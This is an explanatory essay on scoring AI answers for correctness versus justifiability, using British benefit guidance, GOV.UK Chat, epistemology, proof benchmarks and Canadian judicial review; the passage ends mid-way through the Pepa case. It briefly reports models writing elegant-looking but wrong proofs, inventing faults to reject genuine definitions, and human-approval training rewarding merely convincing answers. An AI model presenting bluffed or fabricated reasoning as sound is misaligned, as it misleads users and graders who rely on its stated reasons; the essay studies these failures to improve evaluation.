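# Justifiability and correctness as separate measures of AI answers

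## Correct answers and justifiable answers

An answer is correct if it is true, or if it matches the right answer where the question has one. It is justifiable if its admissible reasons (the facts, sources and rules that it may rest on) give it enough support. The two usually go together, but courts that review official decisions have long treated them separately, often judging whether an official's reasons are adequate without deciding the question again. Philosophers still dispute whether a justified belief can be false. The distinction also matters for scoring language models, some of which are allowed to answer only from a fixed set of documents. Whoever scores them has to decide whether to measure truth or support.

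Decisions about Carer's Allowance, a weekly British benefit for people who spend at least 35 hours a week caring for someone, show how an answer can be justifiable without being correct. Carers lose the benefit in any week they earn more than a set limit, but a 1996 regulation lets officials average fluctuating earnings. In 2020 the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays the benefit, gave staff internal guidance on when to do this. Sayce (2025), in *Independent Review Carers Allowance Overpayments Report*, found the conditions so strict that several officials had never seen a case that met them, and reported that the department had come to doubt whether the guidance fitted the law. In April 2026 the government conceded, in the press release *Unpaid carers impacted by unclear guidance to have debts cancelled*, that its guidance on averaging from 2015 to 2025 "did not accurately reflect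 the law", and it opened a review of more than 200,000 cases.

Suppose that in 2022 the department's staff have an assistant that may use only the 2020 guidance. An official asks it whether the rules allow averaging for a carer whose pay has changed several times. The carer's case meets the terms of the regulation but not those of the guidance. The assistant answers no and cites the right paragraph of the guidance. This answer is incorrect, even though the only source the assistant may use supports it.

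An answer can also be correct without being justifiable, as a lucky guess is, and GOV.UK Chat gave an answer that comes close to this. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Government Digital Service, 2026) announced the launch of the assistant, which answers questions about British public services from the government's published guidance. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which writes tax guidance for people on low incomes, tested it that month. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (LITRG, 2026) describes how the testers told it that a pension came to £33,000 and asked whether the winter heating payment had to be paid back. The chatbot began with a confident no. Repayment depends on total taxable income, with a threshold of £35,000, so the no is right for a pensioner with no other income and may be wrong for one with savings or a part-time job. The chatbot couldn't tell which applied, so its opening answer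 was a guess, though further down it suggested checking and linked to the correct guidance.

### Definitions

C(a) is 1 if answer a is correct and 0 if it is wrong. This only makes sense if the question is specific enough, because the same number can be right for one state and wrong for its neighbour. *GT-FENG* (Feng, 2026), a framework for scoring answers about rules, ties each question to a quantity, a jurisdiction, a date and a legal definition. It counts an answer as correct only if the answer equals the value that the rule sets for that exact combination.

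Some questions have no correct answer. Whether officials *should* average a particular carer's earnings, and over what period, is a matter of judgment, and a 2003 ruling that Sayce quotes accepted that there may be "no necessarily 'right' answer". C is undefined for such questions, but an official's answer can still have good or poor support.

Justifiability takes two further inputs, the set R of admissible reasons and the standard of support s, which is how strongly the reasons must favour an answer for it to pass. Let W(a; R) be how strongly R as a whole favours a. Then J(a; R, s), which is defined without reference to truth, is 1 when W(a; R) is at least s, and 0 otherwise.

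Adding documents to R can remove support for an answer as well as provide it. With only the 2020 guidance in R, the imagined assistant's answer is justifiable. Adding the 1996 regulation, which outranks the guidance, makes it unjustifiable, though the answer is false in both cases. In Feng's example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave 41% of the federal poverty level as Oklahoma's July 2025 income limit for parents on Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. That is wrong, but it was Oklahoma's limit in 2018 (and is Iowa's today). An assistant whose newest Oklahoma table dated from 2018 would have had some support for the figure, but adding the 2025 table would have removed it.

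Attempts to trace errors to their sources are sensitive in the same way. Feng took 981 wrong Medicaid answers from nine models and looked for documented rules with the same values. At first, 58.6% matched only the rules of other states. After Feng added more current and past records from the state each question asked about, that share fell to 33.1%. About two fifths of the drop went beyond what a denser set of records would produce by chance. Matching a value is much weaker than supporting an answer, but both kinds of score depend on R and mean little unless the evaluator states it.

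American tax law shows the effect of changing s. A taxpayer who substantially understates the tax due can owe a penalty of 20% of the underpayment, except on items whose treatment on the return has "substantial authority". The regulation, in eCFR's *Substantial understatement of income tax*, works much like J. It has a closed list of authorities, which includes statutes, court cases and official rulings but excludes treatises and the opinions of tax professionals. It requires weighing the authorities for a position against those on the other side. Its standard is lower than "more likely than not", which requires a better than even chance that the position would be upheld, and higher than "reasonable basis", which a merely arguable position fails under the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011). The same position, with the same authorities behind it, can therefore meet one standard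 and fail a higher one.

The regulation also allows more than one position on the same item to have substantial authority. If two incompatible answers are both justifiable, at least one of them is wrong, so J and C cannot be the same measure at that standard. Raising s above even odds prevents two incompatible answers from both passing, but the one that passes can still be false.

### Justifiable and justified

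An answer can have good support that nobody has stated. Turri's *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification* describes two jurors who have heard the same strong evidence against a man who is in fact guilty. Miss Knowit believes he is guilty because of the evidence, while Miss Not believes it because he looks suspicious. Guilt is a justifiable conclusion for both, because both have sufficient reasons to believe it, but only Miss Knowit's belief is justified. Philosophers more often use the terms propositional and doxastic justification for this distinction, which Silva and Oliveira's *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification* traces to Roderick Firth in 1978. On the common definitions it gives, a person has propositional justification for a claim if she has sufficient reasons to believe it, and doxastic justification if she also believes it and her belief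 is appropriately connected to those reasons.

Readers of an AI answer have only the reasons on the page, which we call the justification, j. The answer is justified if j stays within R and itself supports a to the standard s. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), an evaluation of AI tools for legal research, gives an example. Suppose a tool answers that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage and cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. The answer is correct, and it is justifiable because *Obergefell v. Hodges* established the right in 2015. But it is not justified, because *Miranda* has nothing to do with marriage.

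A grader has to check the steps in a written justification as well as its sources, because an answer can cite the right sources and still reason badly from them. Another of Turri's jurors, Miss Improper, relies on motive, threats, eyewitnesses and fingerprints, but believes that these point to guilt because of her reading of tea leaves. Turri uses her case to argue against the standard view that a belief is justified whenever a person has good reasons and bases the belief on them.

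In *Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada held that where an official must give reasons, those reasons must justify the outcome, and a justifiable outcome alone is not enough (quoted in caselaw.ninja's *Reasonableness Review*). Whether the stated reasons are also the ones that produced the answer is a separate question, called faithfulness. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) distinguish normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, which moved the agent to act. On their view, justification needs only normative reasons.

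### One hundred answers

Suppose a grader has scored 100 answers for both C and J, with R and s fixed throughout. The numbers are invented.

| | Justifiable | Not justifiable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | 20 | 90 |
| Wrong | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

Accuracy is 90% and justifiability is 74%. Twenty answers are correct but not justifiable, and 4 are justifiable but incorrect. The answer about the carer belongs with the 4, and the answer about the heating payment belongs with the 20 if the pensioner has no other income. The two scores differ on 24 answers, but the gap between them is only 16 points because the 4 partly offset the 20.

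The two percentages alone are not enough to reconstruct this table. With the same totals, the number of answers that are both correct and justifiable could be anywhere from 64 to 74. If it is 74, every justifiable answer is correct. If it is 64, all ten wrong answers are justifiable, and a user who carefully checked the sources would catch none of them. Systems this different can have the same two percentages, so an evaluator has to score both properties on each answer.

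The two scores are correlated. Of the 74 justifiable answers, 95% are correct, compared with 77% of the other 26. A service that withheld every answer it could not justify would cut its error rate from 10% to about 5%, but would also withhold 20 correct answers.

Published figures do not always make clear which total they report. The Government Digital Service, in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), put the assistant's accuracy at 90%, up from 76% at the earliest benchmark. But *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), from the same service, defines factual accuracy as "all facts verified against GOV.UK sources". That is closer to J, with the published guidance as R, than to C. An answer that repeated an error in the guidance could pass. (LITRG found lower accuracy in its own tests, though these were few and covered only tax.)

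### Three senses of "separate"

The claim that justifiability is separate from correctness could mean that the two differ in meaning. One possible answer with one property but not the other is enough to show this, and the imagined case of the carer includes such an answer.

It could also mean that neither score is statistically redundant. Two measures can differ in meaning and still agree on nearly every answer a real system gives. If R were complete and free of errors and s were strict, the cell containing 4 might be empty in practice. Showing that neither score is redundant requires counts from real answers, not an invented table, but the scores don't have to be fully independent. If C and J were independent in the table, about 67 answers would be both correct and justifiable, instead of 70. The two scores are related there, but knowing one still leaves much uncertainty about the other.

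The two measures are separate in the most demanding sense if a grader who sees the answer, its justification and R can score justifiability without an answer key. This would matter most where no key exists, as with the judgment calls on averaging. The Government Digital Service has such a criterion, groundedness, which measures whether a response strictly follows the guidance that the system retrieved. A grader can apply it without knowing whether the guidance is right. *Hallucination-Free?* uses the word differently. Its graders assessed groundedness only for responses they had already found correct, and they judged it against the case law that actually governs the question. They therefore needed the right answer first, and their scheme has no category for a wrong answer with good support.

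The sections that follow test all three.

### How language models answer and learn

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. To answer a question, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It produces the justification in the same way as the answer, and nothing in this process guarantees that a cited source exists or supports the claim. Many models also write out reasoning that the user never sees. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, write a response as r = (j, a), where j is the visible justification and a is the answer, and leave hidden reasoning out of j. This convention also suits a measure of justified answers, because users can rely only on what they can read.

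Retrieval is the usual way to restrict a model to a given R. GOV.UK Chat searches the guidance for passages close in meaning to the question and passes them to the model, with instructions to answer only from them. However, the model receives only the passages the search finds, and what it learned in training can still affect its answers.

A model judge is a language model that scores the output of another. The developer gives it the question, the answer and perhaps the sources, and asks for a verdict. The score's meaning depends on the wording of the request. One prompt in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) asks for a single yes or no on whether the answer and the reasoning are both correct, so a "no" doesn't show whether the answer, the reasoning or both were wrong. In another test in the same paper, one model writes a correct answer with a deliberately wrong explanation, and the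 judge has to detect the faulty explanation.

How well such judges stand in for people depends on the set-up. Zhu and colleagues had three small models and 19 undergraduates judge whether answers to 40 competition-style mathematics problems, the only kind of question tested, were correct. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.065 when the models saw only the answer and had to reply at once. It rose to a moderate 0.48 when the models could reason first, and to 0.50 when models and students also saw the justification.

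After a model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model produces responses, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from human approval. People compare pairs of responses and mark the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each response r a score u(r) that predicts these choices, commonly by modeling the probability that people prefer r₁ to r₂ as 1/(1 + e^(u(r₂) − u(r₁))). Developers then train the language model to raise its average score, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the model it was before this stage.

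The choice of reward determines which of the 100 answers in the table are rewarded in training. Training against an answer key rewards all 90 correct answers, including the 20 without adequate support. Training on justifiability would reward 74 answers, including 4 that are false. Training on human approval rewards whichever answers the people comparing responses find convincing, and those people may not have checked the sources or whether the answers are true.

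## Whether a justified answer can be false

The usual argument that justification is separate from truth has two premises: whether an answer is justified depends only on the evidence available to the person giving it, and that evidence can favour a false answer. So a justified answer can be false. This conclusion depends on the word "only". If justification also depended on the answer's truth, a person misled by good evidence would lack justification.

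Before giving his counterexamples to the theory that knowledge is justified true belief, Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, stated without argument that a person can be justified in believing something false. He also assumed that if a person deduces a belief from a justified one, the deduced belief is justified too.

In his first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without realizing it. His conclusion is true and he has good evidence for it, but it isn't knowledge. In the second case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns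 a Ford or their friend Brown is in Barcelona. Jones doesn't own a Ford and is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona.

Both cases begin with a false belief that has good support. If false beliefs could never be justified, Smith would have no justification to carry over to his conclusions, and the counterexamples would fail.

A grader who scored every answer for correctness and justifiability would also miss Smith's luck, since his conclusions pass both tests. An assistant restricted to outdated guidance would pass both too whenever the old rule and the current one gave the same result. To detect such luck, the grader has to check whether the reasons are true.

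### Views on which only knowledge justifies

Williamson (2022), in *Where Did It Come From?*, denies the first premise. He holds that the basic norm for belief is to believe only what one knows. If a belief is justified when it meets that norm, then only knowledge is justified. Nobody can know a falsehood, so no false belief is justified. On this view, the word "true" in "justified true belief" is redundant.

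Heil (2022), in *Finding Excuses for J=K*, illustrates the view that only knowledge justifies with two museum visitors. Mary sees a piece of jewellery with many features of Victorian work and concludes that it is Victorian. She is looking at an indistinguishable fake, which the museum has put on display after a tip about a robbery. Mark comes a few days later, when the original is back, and forms the same belief on the same grounds. On this view, Mark's belief is justified and Mary's isn't, although neither visitor could have told the fake from the original.

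Defenders of the view say that Mary has an excuse rather than a justification. Littlejohn's *A Plea for Epistemic Excuses* takes this distinction from the philosopher J. L. Austin. Justifying an action means showing that there was sufficient reason for it, while excusing it means admitting that there wasn't but arguing that blame would be unfair. In Williamson's example, a woman promises to return a borrowed book, but a thief steals it. She did her best and has an excellent excuse, but she still broke her promise.

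Littlejohn argues that being rational does not make Mary's belief justified, because equating rationality with justification leads to contradiction. His argument is abstract, but an example can illustrate it. Suppose a pharmacist must withhold a drug from anyone allergic to it, and a patient's records wrongly show no allergy, through no fault of the pharmacist. It is rational for her to think that she may dispense the drug. If whatever is rational is justified, then she is justified in doing what the rule forbids. One could avoid this result by denying that anyone can be rationally mistaken about whether a rule applies, but Littlejohn finds this implausible because strong evidence about almost anything can mislead.

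His main opponent, Stewart Cohen, accepts that rules for action can depend on facts the agent doesn't know. He thinks rules for belief are different, because a person who believes what her evidence supports has done everything we could ask of her as a believer. The pharmacist's *belief* that there is no allergy would then be justified even though her action was not.

### The new evil demon

Suppose a person's experiences, memories and habits of reasoning exactly match yours, but a powerful demon deceives her about everything around her. Her beliefs about her surroundings are false, though they rest on the same apparent evidence as yours. Descartes used a demon of this kind to ask whether anyone knows anything about the world. In the early 1980s, Cohen and Keith Lehrer used it to ask whether the deceived person is any less justified than you are. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's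 *The New Evil Demon Problem*, most epistemologists who have discussed the case share the intuition that she is no less justified.

If they are right, a justified belief can be false. Cohen argues that the victim has every reason for her beliefs that you have for yours, and that a deception she can't detect should not count against her. Anyone who calls her unjustified also seems committed to calling her irrational or careless, yet nobody can point to a step where her reasoning went wrong.

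Littlejohn agrees that there is something good about the way the victim forms her beliefs, but he doesn't think this shows they are justified. People react just as favourably to someone in the pharmacist's position, who has broken a rule. Williamson thinks people confuse judging the believer with judging the belief. The victim has the same dispositions as you, and in normal surroundings they would give her knowledge. Williamson also accuses his opponents of cheating when they treat it as true by definition both that a justified belief is one that meets the basic norm for belief and that the victim's beliefs are as justified as yours. Together these claims assume that meeting the norm can't depend on the outside world, which is the point in dispute.

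The appeal to excuses faces a difficulty, which Heil takes from Jessica Brown. Anna and Bertrand have each promised to fetch their grandmother from the airport, and both arrive late because they misjudged the drive. Anna drives the route regularly, has never needed more than an hour, and allows an hour and a half, but a motorway pile-up gridlocks the whole town. Bertrand is flirting with a colleague at an office party and convinces himself by wishful thinking that half an hour is enough. Both beliefs are false, but only Anna seems to have an excuse.

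Williamson's account excuses a false belief if someone generally disposed to gain knowledge would form it in that situation. Bertrand could be such a person on an off day, so he gets an excuse too. Heil fixes this by asking how the particular belief came about. Anna keeps her excuse because she generalised from many past drives, which is a way of gaining knowledge. Bertrand loses his because he relied on wishful thinking, which isn't.

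With this repair, the view that only knowledge justifies needs a second scale that ranks false beliefs by how well the believer arrived at them. J, the score for justifiability, partly provides this scale by separating false answers that have adequate support from those that don't. Williamson allows degrees of justification, measured by how probable a belief is on the evidence, so a false belief can be justified to some degree but never fully. Someone who accepts his view can therefore keep J under another name.

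A justified answer can be false even when all the reasons for it are true. All of Anna's evidence about her past drives was true, and she still drew a false conclusion from it. Only a requirement that the conclusion itself be true, or known, would rule this out.

The distinction between justification and excuse is still useful in practice. British officials who followed the faulty guidance on carers' earnings had an excuse, but that didn't make their decisions lawful.

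### True answers without reasons

A standard example of the converse, a true answer that lacks justification, comes from the philosopher Laurence BonJour. In 1980 he described a man called Norman who, on certain subjects and under normal conditions, is a completely reliable clairvoyant. Norman has no evidence for or against the existence of such a power, and none that he has it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York, but he has no evidence about where the president is. BonJour concluded that Norman's belief is not justified, because from Norman's own point of view it is no better than a hunch.

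Legal philosophers have a related puzzle, the proof paradox. Of a hundred prisoners in a yard, ninety-nine riot and one refuses, but nobody can tell which one refused. The prosecutor charges one of the hundred, and the only evidence against him is that ninety-nine of them rioted. The defendant is 99% likely to be guilty, a higher probability than much eyewitness testimony could provide. Yet most people who consider the case think a court should not convict him.

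The prisoner case creates a problem for measuring W, the strength with which the admissible reasons favour an answer. The natural measure is the probability of the answer given those reasons, and on that measure the verdict against the prisoner passes any standard up to 99%. Anyone who wants the verdict to fail has to exclude bare statistics from the admissible reasons or measure W differently.

A common suggestion is that good evidence should depend on the facts of the case at hand. The number 99 would have been the same if the defendant had been the one who refused, whereas an honest witness would probably have told a different story. *Justification knowledge and normality* (Littlejohn, 2020) discusses the same problem for lotteries. A belief based on another person's word can be justified, but a belief that a ticket will lose apparently can't be if it is based on the odds alone. Littlejohn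 describes Jonathan Sutton's solution, which is that justified belief is the same thing as knowledge and nobody knows from the odds that a ticket has lost. The conditions that rule out luck in knowledge have little to do with how probable a belief is, so longer odds would not turn the belief into knowledge.

### Reliable processes as justification

Reliabilists reply that Norman doesn't need reasons, because a reliable process is itself a justification. On Alvin Goldman's 1979 definition, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a belief is justified if it was produced by processes that are reliable in the believer's kind of environment, and if no other reliable process available to her would have led her to drop it. The second condition lets reliabilists agree with BonJour in some cases. If Norman could have reflected that he had no reason to trust a sudden conviction about the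 president, and would then have given it up, his belief isn't justified.

The evil demon case is a problem for this view too, since none of the victim's processes are reliable. Goldman tried several repairs. In one, he judged a process by whether it is reliable in "normal worlds", meaning worlds that fit our general beliefs about the actual one. The victim's beliefs then count as justified, because perception is reliable in such worlds. But critics pointed out that clairvoyance could then never justify anything, even in a world where it worked as well as sight. Later he distinguished strong justification, which requires a reliable process, from weak justification, where the process is unreliable but the believer is blameless. BonJour objected that the victim is supposed to be *as* justified as we are, and this gives her a different and lesser kind of justification.

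Suppose a language model answers 99% of yes-or-no questions in some field correctly but can give no reasons. If users have no other reliable way of checking its answers, every belief they form by trusting it is justified under Goldman's definition, including the 1% that are false. So a reliabilist can also accept that justified answers can be false. But justifiability then adds little to accuracy as a measure, because all of a system's answers count as justified if its accuracy is above some threshold, and otherwise none do.

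Whether an answer counts as justified also depends on how broadly one describes the process that produced it. A model that is right on 99% of questions about welfare benefits might be right on only 60% of those about irregular pay, and it is unclear which rate should decide whether an answer about irregular pay is justified. The same difficulty arises with the prisoners. A program that always answered "He took part in the riot" would be highly reliable, because it would be right about 99 of the 100, but few people would accept its output as grounds for a conviction.

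An evaluator can decide for each system whether its track record is an admissible reason for accepting its answers. If an assistant may answer only from published guidance, its track record is not admissible, so an unexplained answer needs support from the guidance no matter how often the assistant has been right before.

### Justifying a decision as showing that it is correct

Some AI ethicists think a track record is the wrong kind of reason to offer people. They think justifying a decision means helping the people it affects understand why it is correct, by pointing to the features that make it so. For example, a medical treatment is the right one if it serves the patient's interests and fits her priorities, so a justification has to mention those. A prisoner refused parole wants to know why the board considers her dangerous, and being told that its psychiatrist is usually right doesn't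 explain that.

They also argue that good reasons can outweigh a better track record. Suppose system A is right 99% of the time and gives no reasons, system B is right 80% of the time and explains itself, and the two disagree on a yes-or-no question. If B's explanation exposes something that A has missed, the user should side with B. This is possible, but the explanation has to be very good. If the systems' errors are independent, the chance that A is right and B is wrong is 0.99 × 0.20, or 19.8%, and the chance of the reverse is 0.01 × 0.80, or 0.8%. Before reading B's explanation, the user should therefore think A about 25 times as likely to be right. The explanation should change her mind only if B is more than 25 times as likely to produce one that good when it is right as when it is wrong. A document that settles the question could be enough, but a fluent paragraph probably wouldn't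 be.

If justifying a decision means showing that it is correct, no wrong decision can be justified. The four answers in the earlier table that were justifiable but wrong would then have only apparent justifications. But a grader who has only the answers and their sources couldn't tell those four from the 70 that were both justifiable and correct. On this definition, scoring justification requires an answer key, so it can't be a separate measure in the most demanding sense. A grader without a key can still score how far the admissible reasons support an answer, which is what J measures.

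Correctness can also depend on supporting evidence. On the same view, a treatment decision may count as correct only if the evidence available to the doctor supports the outcome she expects. Choosing a well-supported treatment that turned out badly could then have been the correct decision. If correctness includes this condition, an evaluator has to assess the evidence before scoring correctness.

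### Proofs and final answers

In mathematics, the second premise fails. If the admissible reasons are true axioms and the standard of support is a valid proof, the reasons can't favour a false answer, so every justifiable answer is correct. Every correct answer to a competition problem is also justifiable, even a lucky guess, because a proof exists whether or not anyone has stated it. (Questions that the axioms leave open are an exception.) Scores for correctness and justifiability would therefore be identical on competition problems. But a correct answer is justified only if the argument the model wrote down is itself a proof.

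Measuring this requires grading the answer and the argument on the same solution. AIMS's *MathArena* describes a benchmark that checks final answers on problems that have them and uses judges to grade written proofs on problems that ask for them, so its scores can't show how many right answers came with a flawed argument. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, built ProofRank, a benchmark that checks both. Models must write a full proof for each of its 382 competition problems, all of which have known final answers. A model judge first compares the final answer with the key, then checks whether each step follows from the problem, an earlier step or a standard mathematical fact. The second check is meant to remove incomplete solutions and those that reach the right answer by luck. A solution counts towards a model's accuracy only if it passes both checks.

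This filter still needs the answer key. Petrov and colleagues chose problems with known answers because knowing the answer makes judging easier for a weaker model. They compared the filter with a stronger model's judgments of full proofs on 200 solutions, settled the disagreements by hand, and found the filter 93.5% accurate. They also found that models often write elegant-looking but incorrect proofs when they fail to solve a problem.

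Scores for written proofs were still well below perfect in mid-2026. *ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad-level combinatorics, gave less than full credit to 43.5% of GPT-5.5's 400 proof attempts, 50.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and 61.2% of Kimi K2.6's. Small gaps in otherwise good arguments were a minor cause. Of the 2,945 attempts by all models that fell short, 41% lacked the central idea and 20% set out to prove the wrong claim. An unjustified leap was the main fault in only 5%. (Another 11% had formatting problems or received no score.)

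The gap between right answers and right reasoning may be closing. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' final answers were right about 16 percentage points more often than their reasoning. It also cites a study in which the gap grew with model size. In its own tests, however, the best and largest models had the smallest gaps. If this trend continues, a right final answer will become better evidence that the model has a proof, though it still won't guarantee one.

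Showing a grader a model solution doesn't always help. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a faulty proof to which a human grader had given 2 points out of 7. A small model given the marking scheme awarded the proof full marks in all 16 attempts. Without the scheme, it checked the proof claim by claim, found four structural errors and graded it almost five points lower. Probably the faulty proof resembled the right one, and the small model matched it against the scheme without checking the steps. Larger models didn't have this problem, and the scheme helped them distribute marks.

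However, grading without a reference is hard. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) includes a test in which models saw only a problem and a proposed solution, and had difficulty placing the solution in one of four categories, from incorrect to fully correct. An automatic grader with reference solutions and marking guidelines ranked models reliably, but its scores also covered 30 problems, so errors on single proofs could average out.

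Machine-checked proofs remove much of the uncertainty about whether a justified answer is correct. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows by its rules, so nobody has to judge whether the argument is valid. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the question, because the program would accept a valid proof of a different claim.

Acceptance also doesn't show how much of the argument came from the model. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) tested models on proofs that a change to a program preserves its behaviour. Models could assume intermediate claims without deriving them, and an automated solver, cvc5, could then confirm those claims. Two models, Sol and Luna, both produced accepted proofs on 146 tasks. Of these proofs, 93 of Sol's and two of Luna's contained no assumptions. Assumptions covered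 about 7% of the statements in Sol's proofs and 77% in Luna's. Both models' conclusions are equally secure, but the solver supplied most of the support for Luna's.

### Right verdicts with faulty reasoning

Outside mathematics, people usually have to judge the reasoning themselves. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) did this for 1,200 answers in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*. They took 4,618 definitions from an international standard for software vocabulary and falsified a copy of each by deleting a phrase or swapping key words. They asked five models, one of them both with and without its reasoning mode, whether each definition was correct and why. For each of these six set-ups, they read 200 explanations, half for right verdicts and half for wrong ones.

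Most of the models rejected too many genuine definitions. GPT-5.2 without reasoning caught 96% of the falsified definitions but also rejected 84% of the genuine ones, and the explanations for such rejections usually described a fault that did not exist. Claude Opus 4.6, the exception, accepted 75% of the genuine definitions but caught only 63% of the falsified ones.

Applying the rates from the 200 explanations to all the verdicts gives rough estimates of how often verdict and reasoning went together:

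| Share of all verdicts | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, sound reasoning | 58% | 65% | 49% |
| Right verdict, faulty reasoning | 11% | 0% | 7% |
| Wrong verdict, sound reasoning | 13% | 21% | 7% |
| Wrong verdict, faulty reasoning | 18% | 14% | 37% |

The choice of measure can change which model looks better. Opus 4.6 has the highest accuracy, 69% against 65% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. But when a right verdict counts only if the reasoning is sound, GPT-5.2 with reasoning leads 65% to 58%. Each rate rests on only 50 explanations, so the size of that lead is uncertain.

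In nearly nine tenths of Opus 4.6's cases in the row for wrong verdicts with sound reasoning, the model had noticed what was wrong with a falsified definition and accepted it anyway. Its reasons counted against its verdict, so these verdicts were wrong but not justified. For example, one falsified definition of "demand paging", a way of managing computer memory, no longer mentioned that pages move to main storage. Opus 4.6 explained that pages are loaded "into main memory only when they are referenced", but still accepted the definition.

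GPT-5.2 with reasoning comes closer. In almost all of its cases in that row, it rejected a genuine definition for accurate reasons but demanded more precision than the standard does. Its reasons support the verdict if a definition has to be that precise. The prompt asked only whether the definition was correct and didn't specify how precise it had to be.

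## How courts judge reasons without deciding the question again

Canadian courts have two ways of reviewing an official's decision, which correspond roughly to scoring an answer for correctness and for justifiability. In correctness review, judges work out the right answer themselves and compare the decision with it. In reasonableness review, they read the official's reasons and ask whether those reasons support the decision. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019) made reasonableness review the default. Courts still use correctness review for constitutional questions, legal questions of central importance to the whole legal system, disputes about the boundary between agencies' powers, and questions of law where a statute gives a right of appeal to a court.

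Judges who apply reasonableness review could usually answer the question themselves, but they refrain because the legislature gave the decision to somebody else. A grader without an answer key has to assess the reasons alone. A judge, by contrast, will often have a view on the right answer, and that view can affect how she reads the reasons.

### Vavilov

Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto in 1994 to two Russian intelligence officers living in Canada under false names. He grew up believing he was Canadian, and learned who his parents were only when American authorities arrested them in 2010. He received a certificate of Canadian citizenship in 2013, but the Registrar of Citizenship cancelled it the next year. People born in Canada are normally citizens, but the law makes an exception for some children of diplomats, consular officers and any "other representative or employee in Canada of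 a foreign government". The Registrar decided that this phrase covered spies.

Her letter to Vavilov did not analyse the phrase. She had relied on a 12-page report by a junior analyst, who compared the exception with an earlier version of the law. The old version mentioned employees attached to an embassy or consulate. The current one drops that condition, so the analyst inferred that it applies to other employees too.

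The first judge to review the decision applied the correctness test and agreed with the Registrar. The Supreme Court applied the reasonableness test, which is meant to be more forgiving, and found against her. A court's idea of the correct answer comes from a judge's reasoning, so it is more likely to be mistaken than the answer key to a mathematics competition.

The Supreme Court described two kinds of flaw that can make a decision unreasonable. The first is illogical reasoning, because it is circular, poses a false dilemma, generalises without grounds, starts from an absurd premise or reaches a conclusion that doesn't follow. The second is reasoning that cannot be justified given the facts and the law. To check for this, judges consider the statute, other relevant law, the usual principles for interpreting statutes, the evidence, the parties' arguments, the agency's past decisions and the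 effect on the person concerned.

The Registrar's reasoning had the second kind of flaw. The court accepted that the disputed phrase, read alone, could cover a spy. But a neighbouring clause makes a similar exception for staff of international organisations, and only if their diplomatic immunities are equivalent to those of the people covered by the clause the Registrar relied on. That comparison makes little sense unless the people covered by her clause have immunities, and Vavilov's parents had none. The Registrar also never responded to Vavilov's argument that the exception exists because nobody should be both a citizen and immune from the country's laws.

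The person challenging the decision has to show a flaw that is central to it. Judges should not demand perfection or go on what the court called a "line-by-line treasure hunt for error", and they do not normally reweigh the evidence. These rules keep the standard of support, s, well below what a judge might require before reaching the same conclusion herself.

### A good outcome with bad reasons

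Under paragraph 86 of the judgment, an outcome must be justifiable, and the official's own reasons must justify it to the person affected. If those reasons fail, judges should not ordinarily write better ones, because that would let officials escape the duty to explain their decisions.

The court's example was an earlier case in which a campaigner for passengers' rights complained that Delta Air Lines discriminated against obese travellers. The transport regulator refused to hear him because he was not affected. The Supreme Court sent the matter back. It accepted that refusing the complaint might have been a reasonable outcome, but found that the regulator had reached it by an unreasonable chain of analysis.

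Judges may still read the reasons generously. They can use the evidence, the parties' arguments, published policies and the agency's earlier decisions to understand a step the official left out. In one unusual case, they relied on reasons from an agency's past decisions because everyone agreed that the official would have given the same reasons if asked. But an agency can't send someone inadequate reasons and then defend its decision with internal records the person never saw. A grader could apply the same rule to AI answers, filling small gaps from the cited sources but giving no credit for hidden reasoning.

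Some texts that look like reasons also don't count as reasons. Administrative Law Matters' *The Meaning of Reasonableness Review after Vavilov* notes that courts have since rejected boilerplate that ignores the evidence and arguments in the case. A decision that repeats the statute, summarises both sides and then announces a conclusion fails for the same reason, because it doesn't explain how the statute and arguments lead to that conclusion. Language models easily produce text like this.

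### Pepa

Dorinela Pepa arrived from Albania in 2018 with a permanent resident visa as her father's dependent child. At the border she told officials that she had recently married, which meant she no longer qualified. They let her in while they looked into it. Her visa expired on 16 September because her medical documents expired then. Her hearing began nine days later and ended in a removal order that barred her from Canada for five years.

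The law allows a foreign national "who holds a permanent resident visa" to appeal against such an order, but does not specify when the person must hold it. The Immigration Appeal Division, a tribunal, decided that the relevant time was when officials made the order. Pepa's visa had expired by then, so the tribunal refused to hear her appeal. Two lower courts found the tribunal's decision reasonable.

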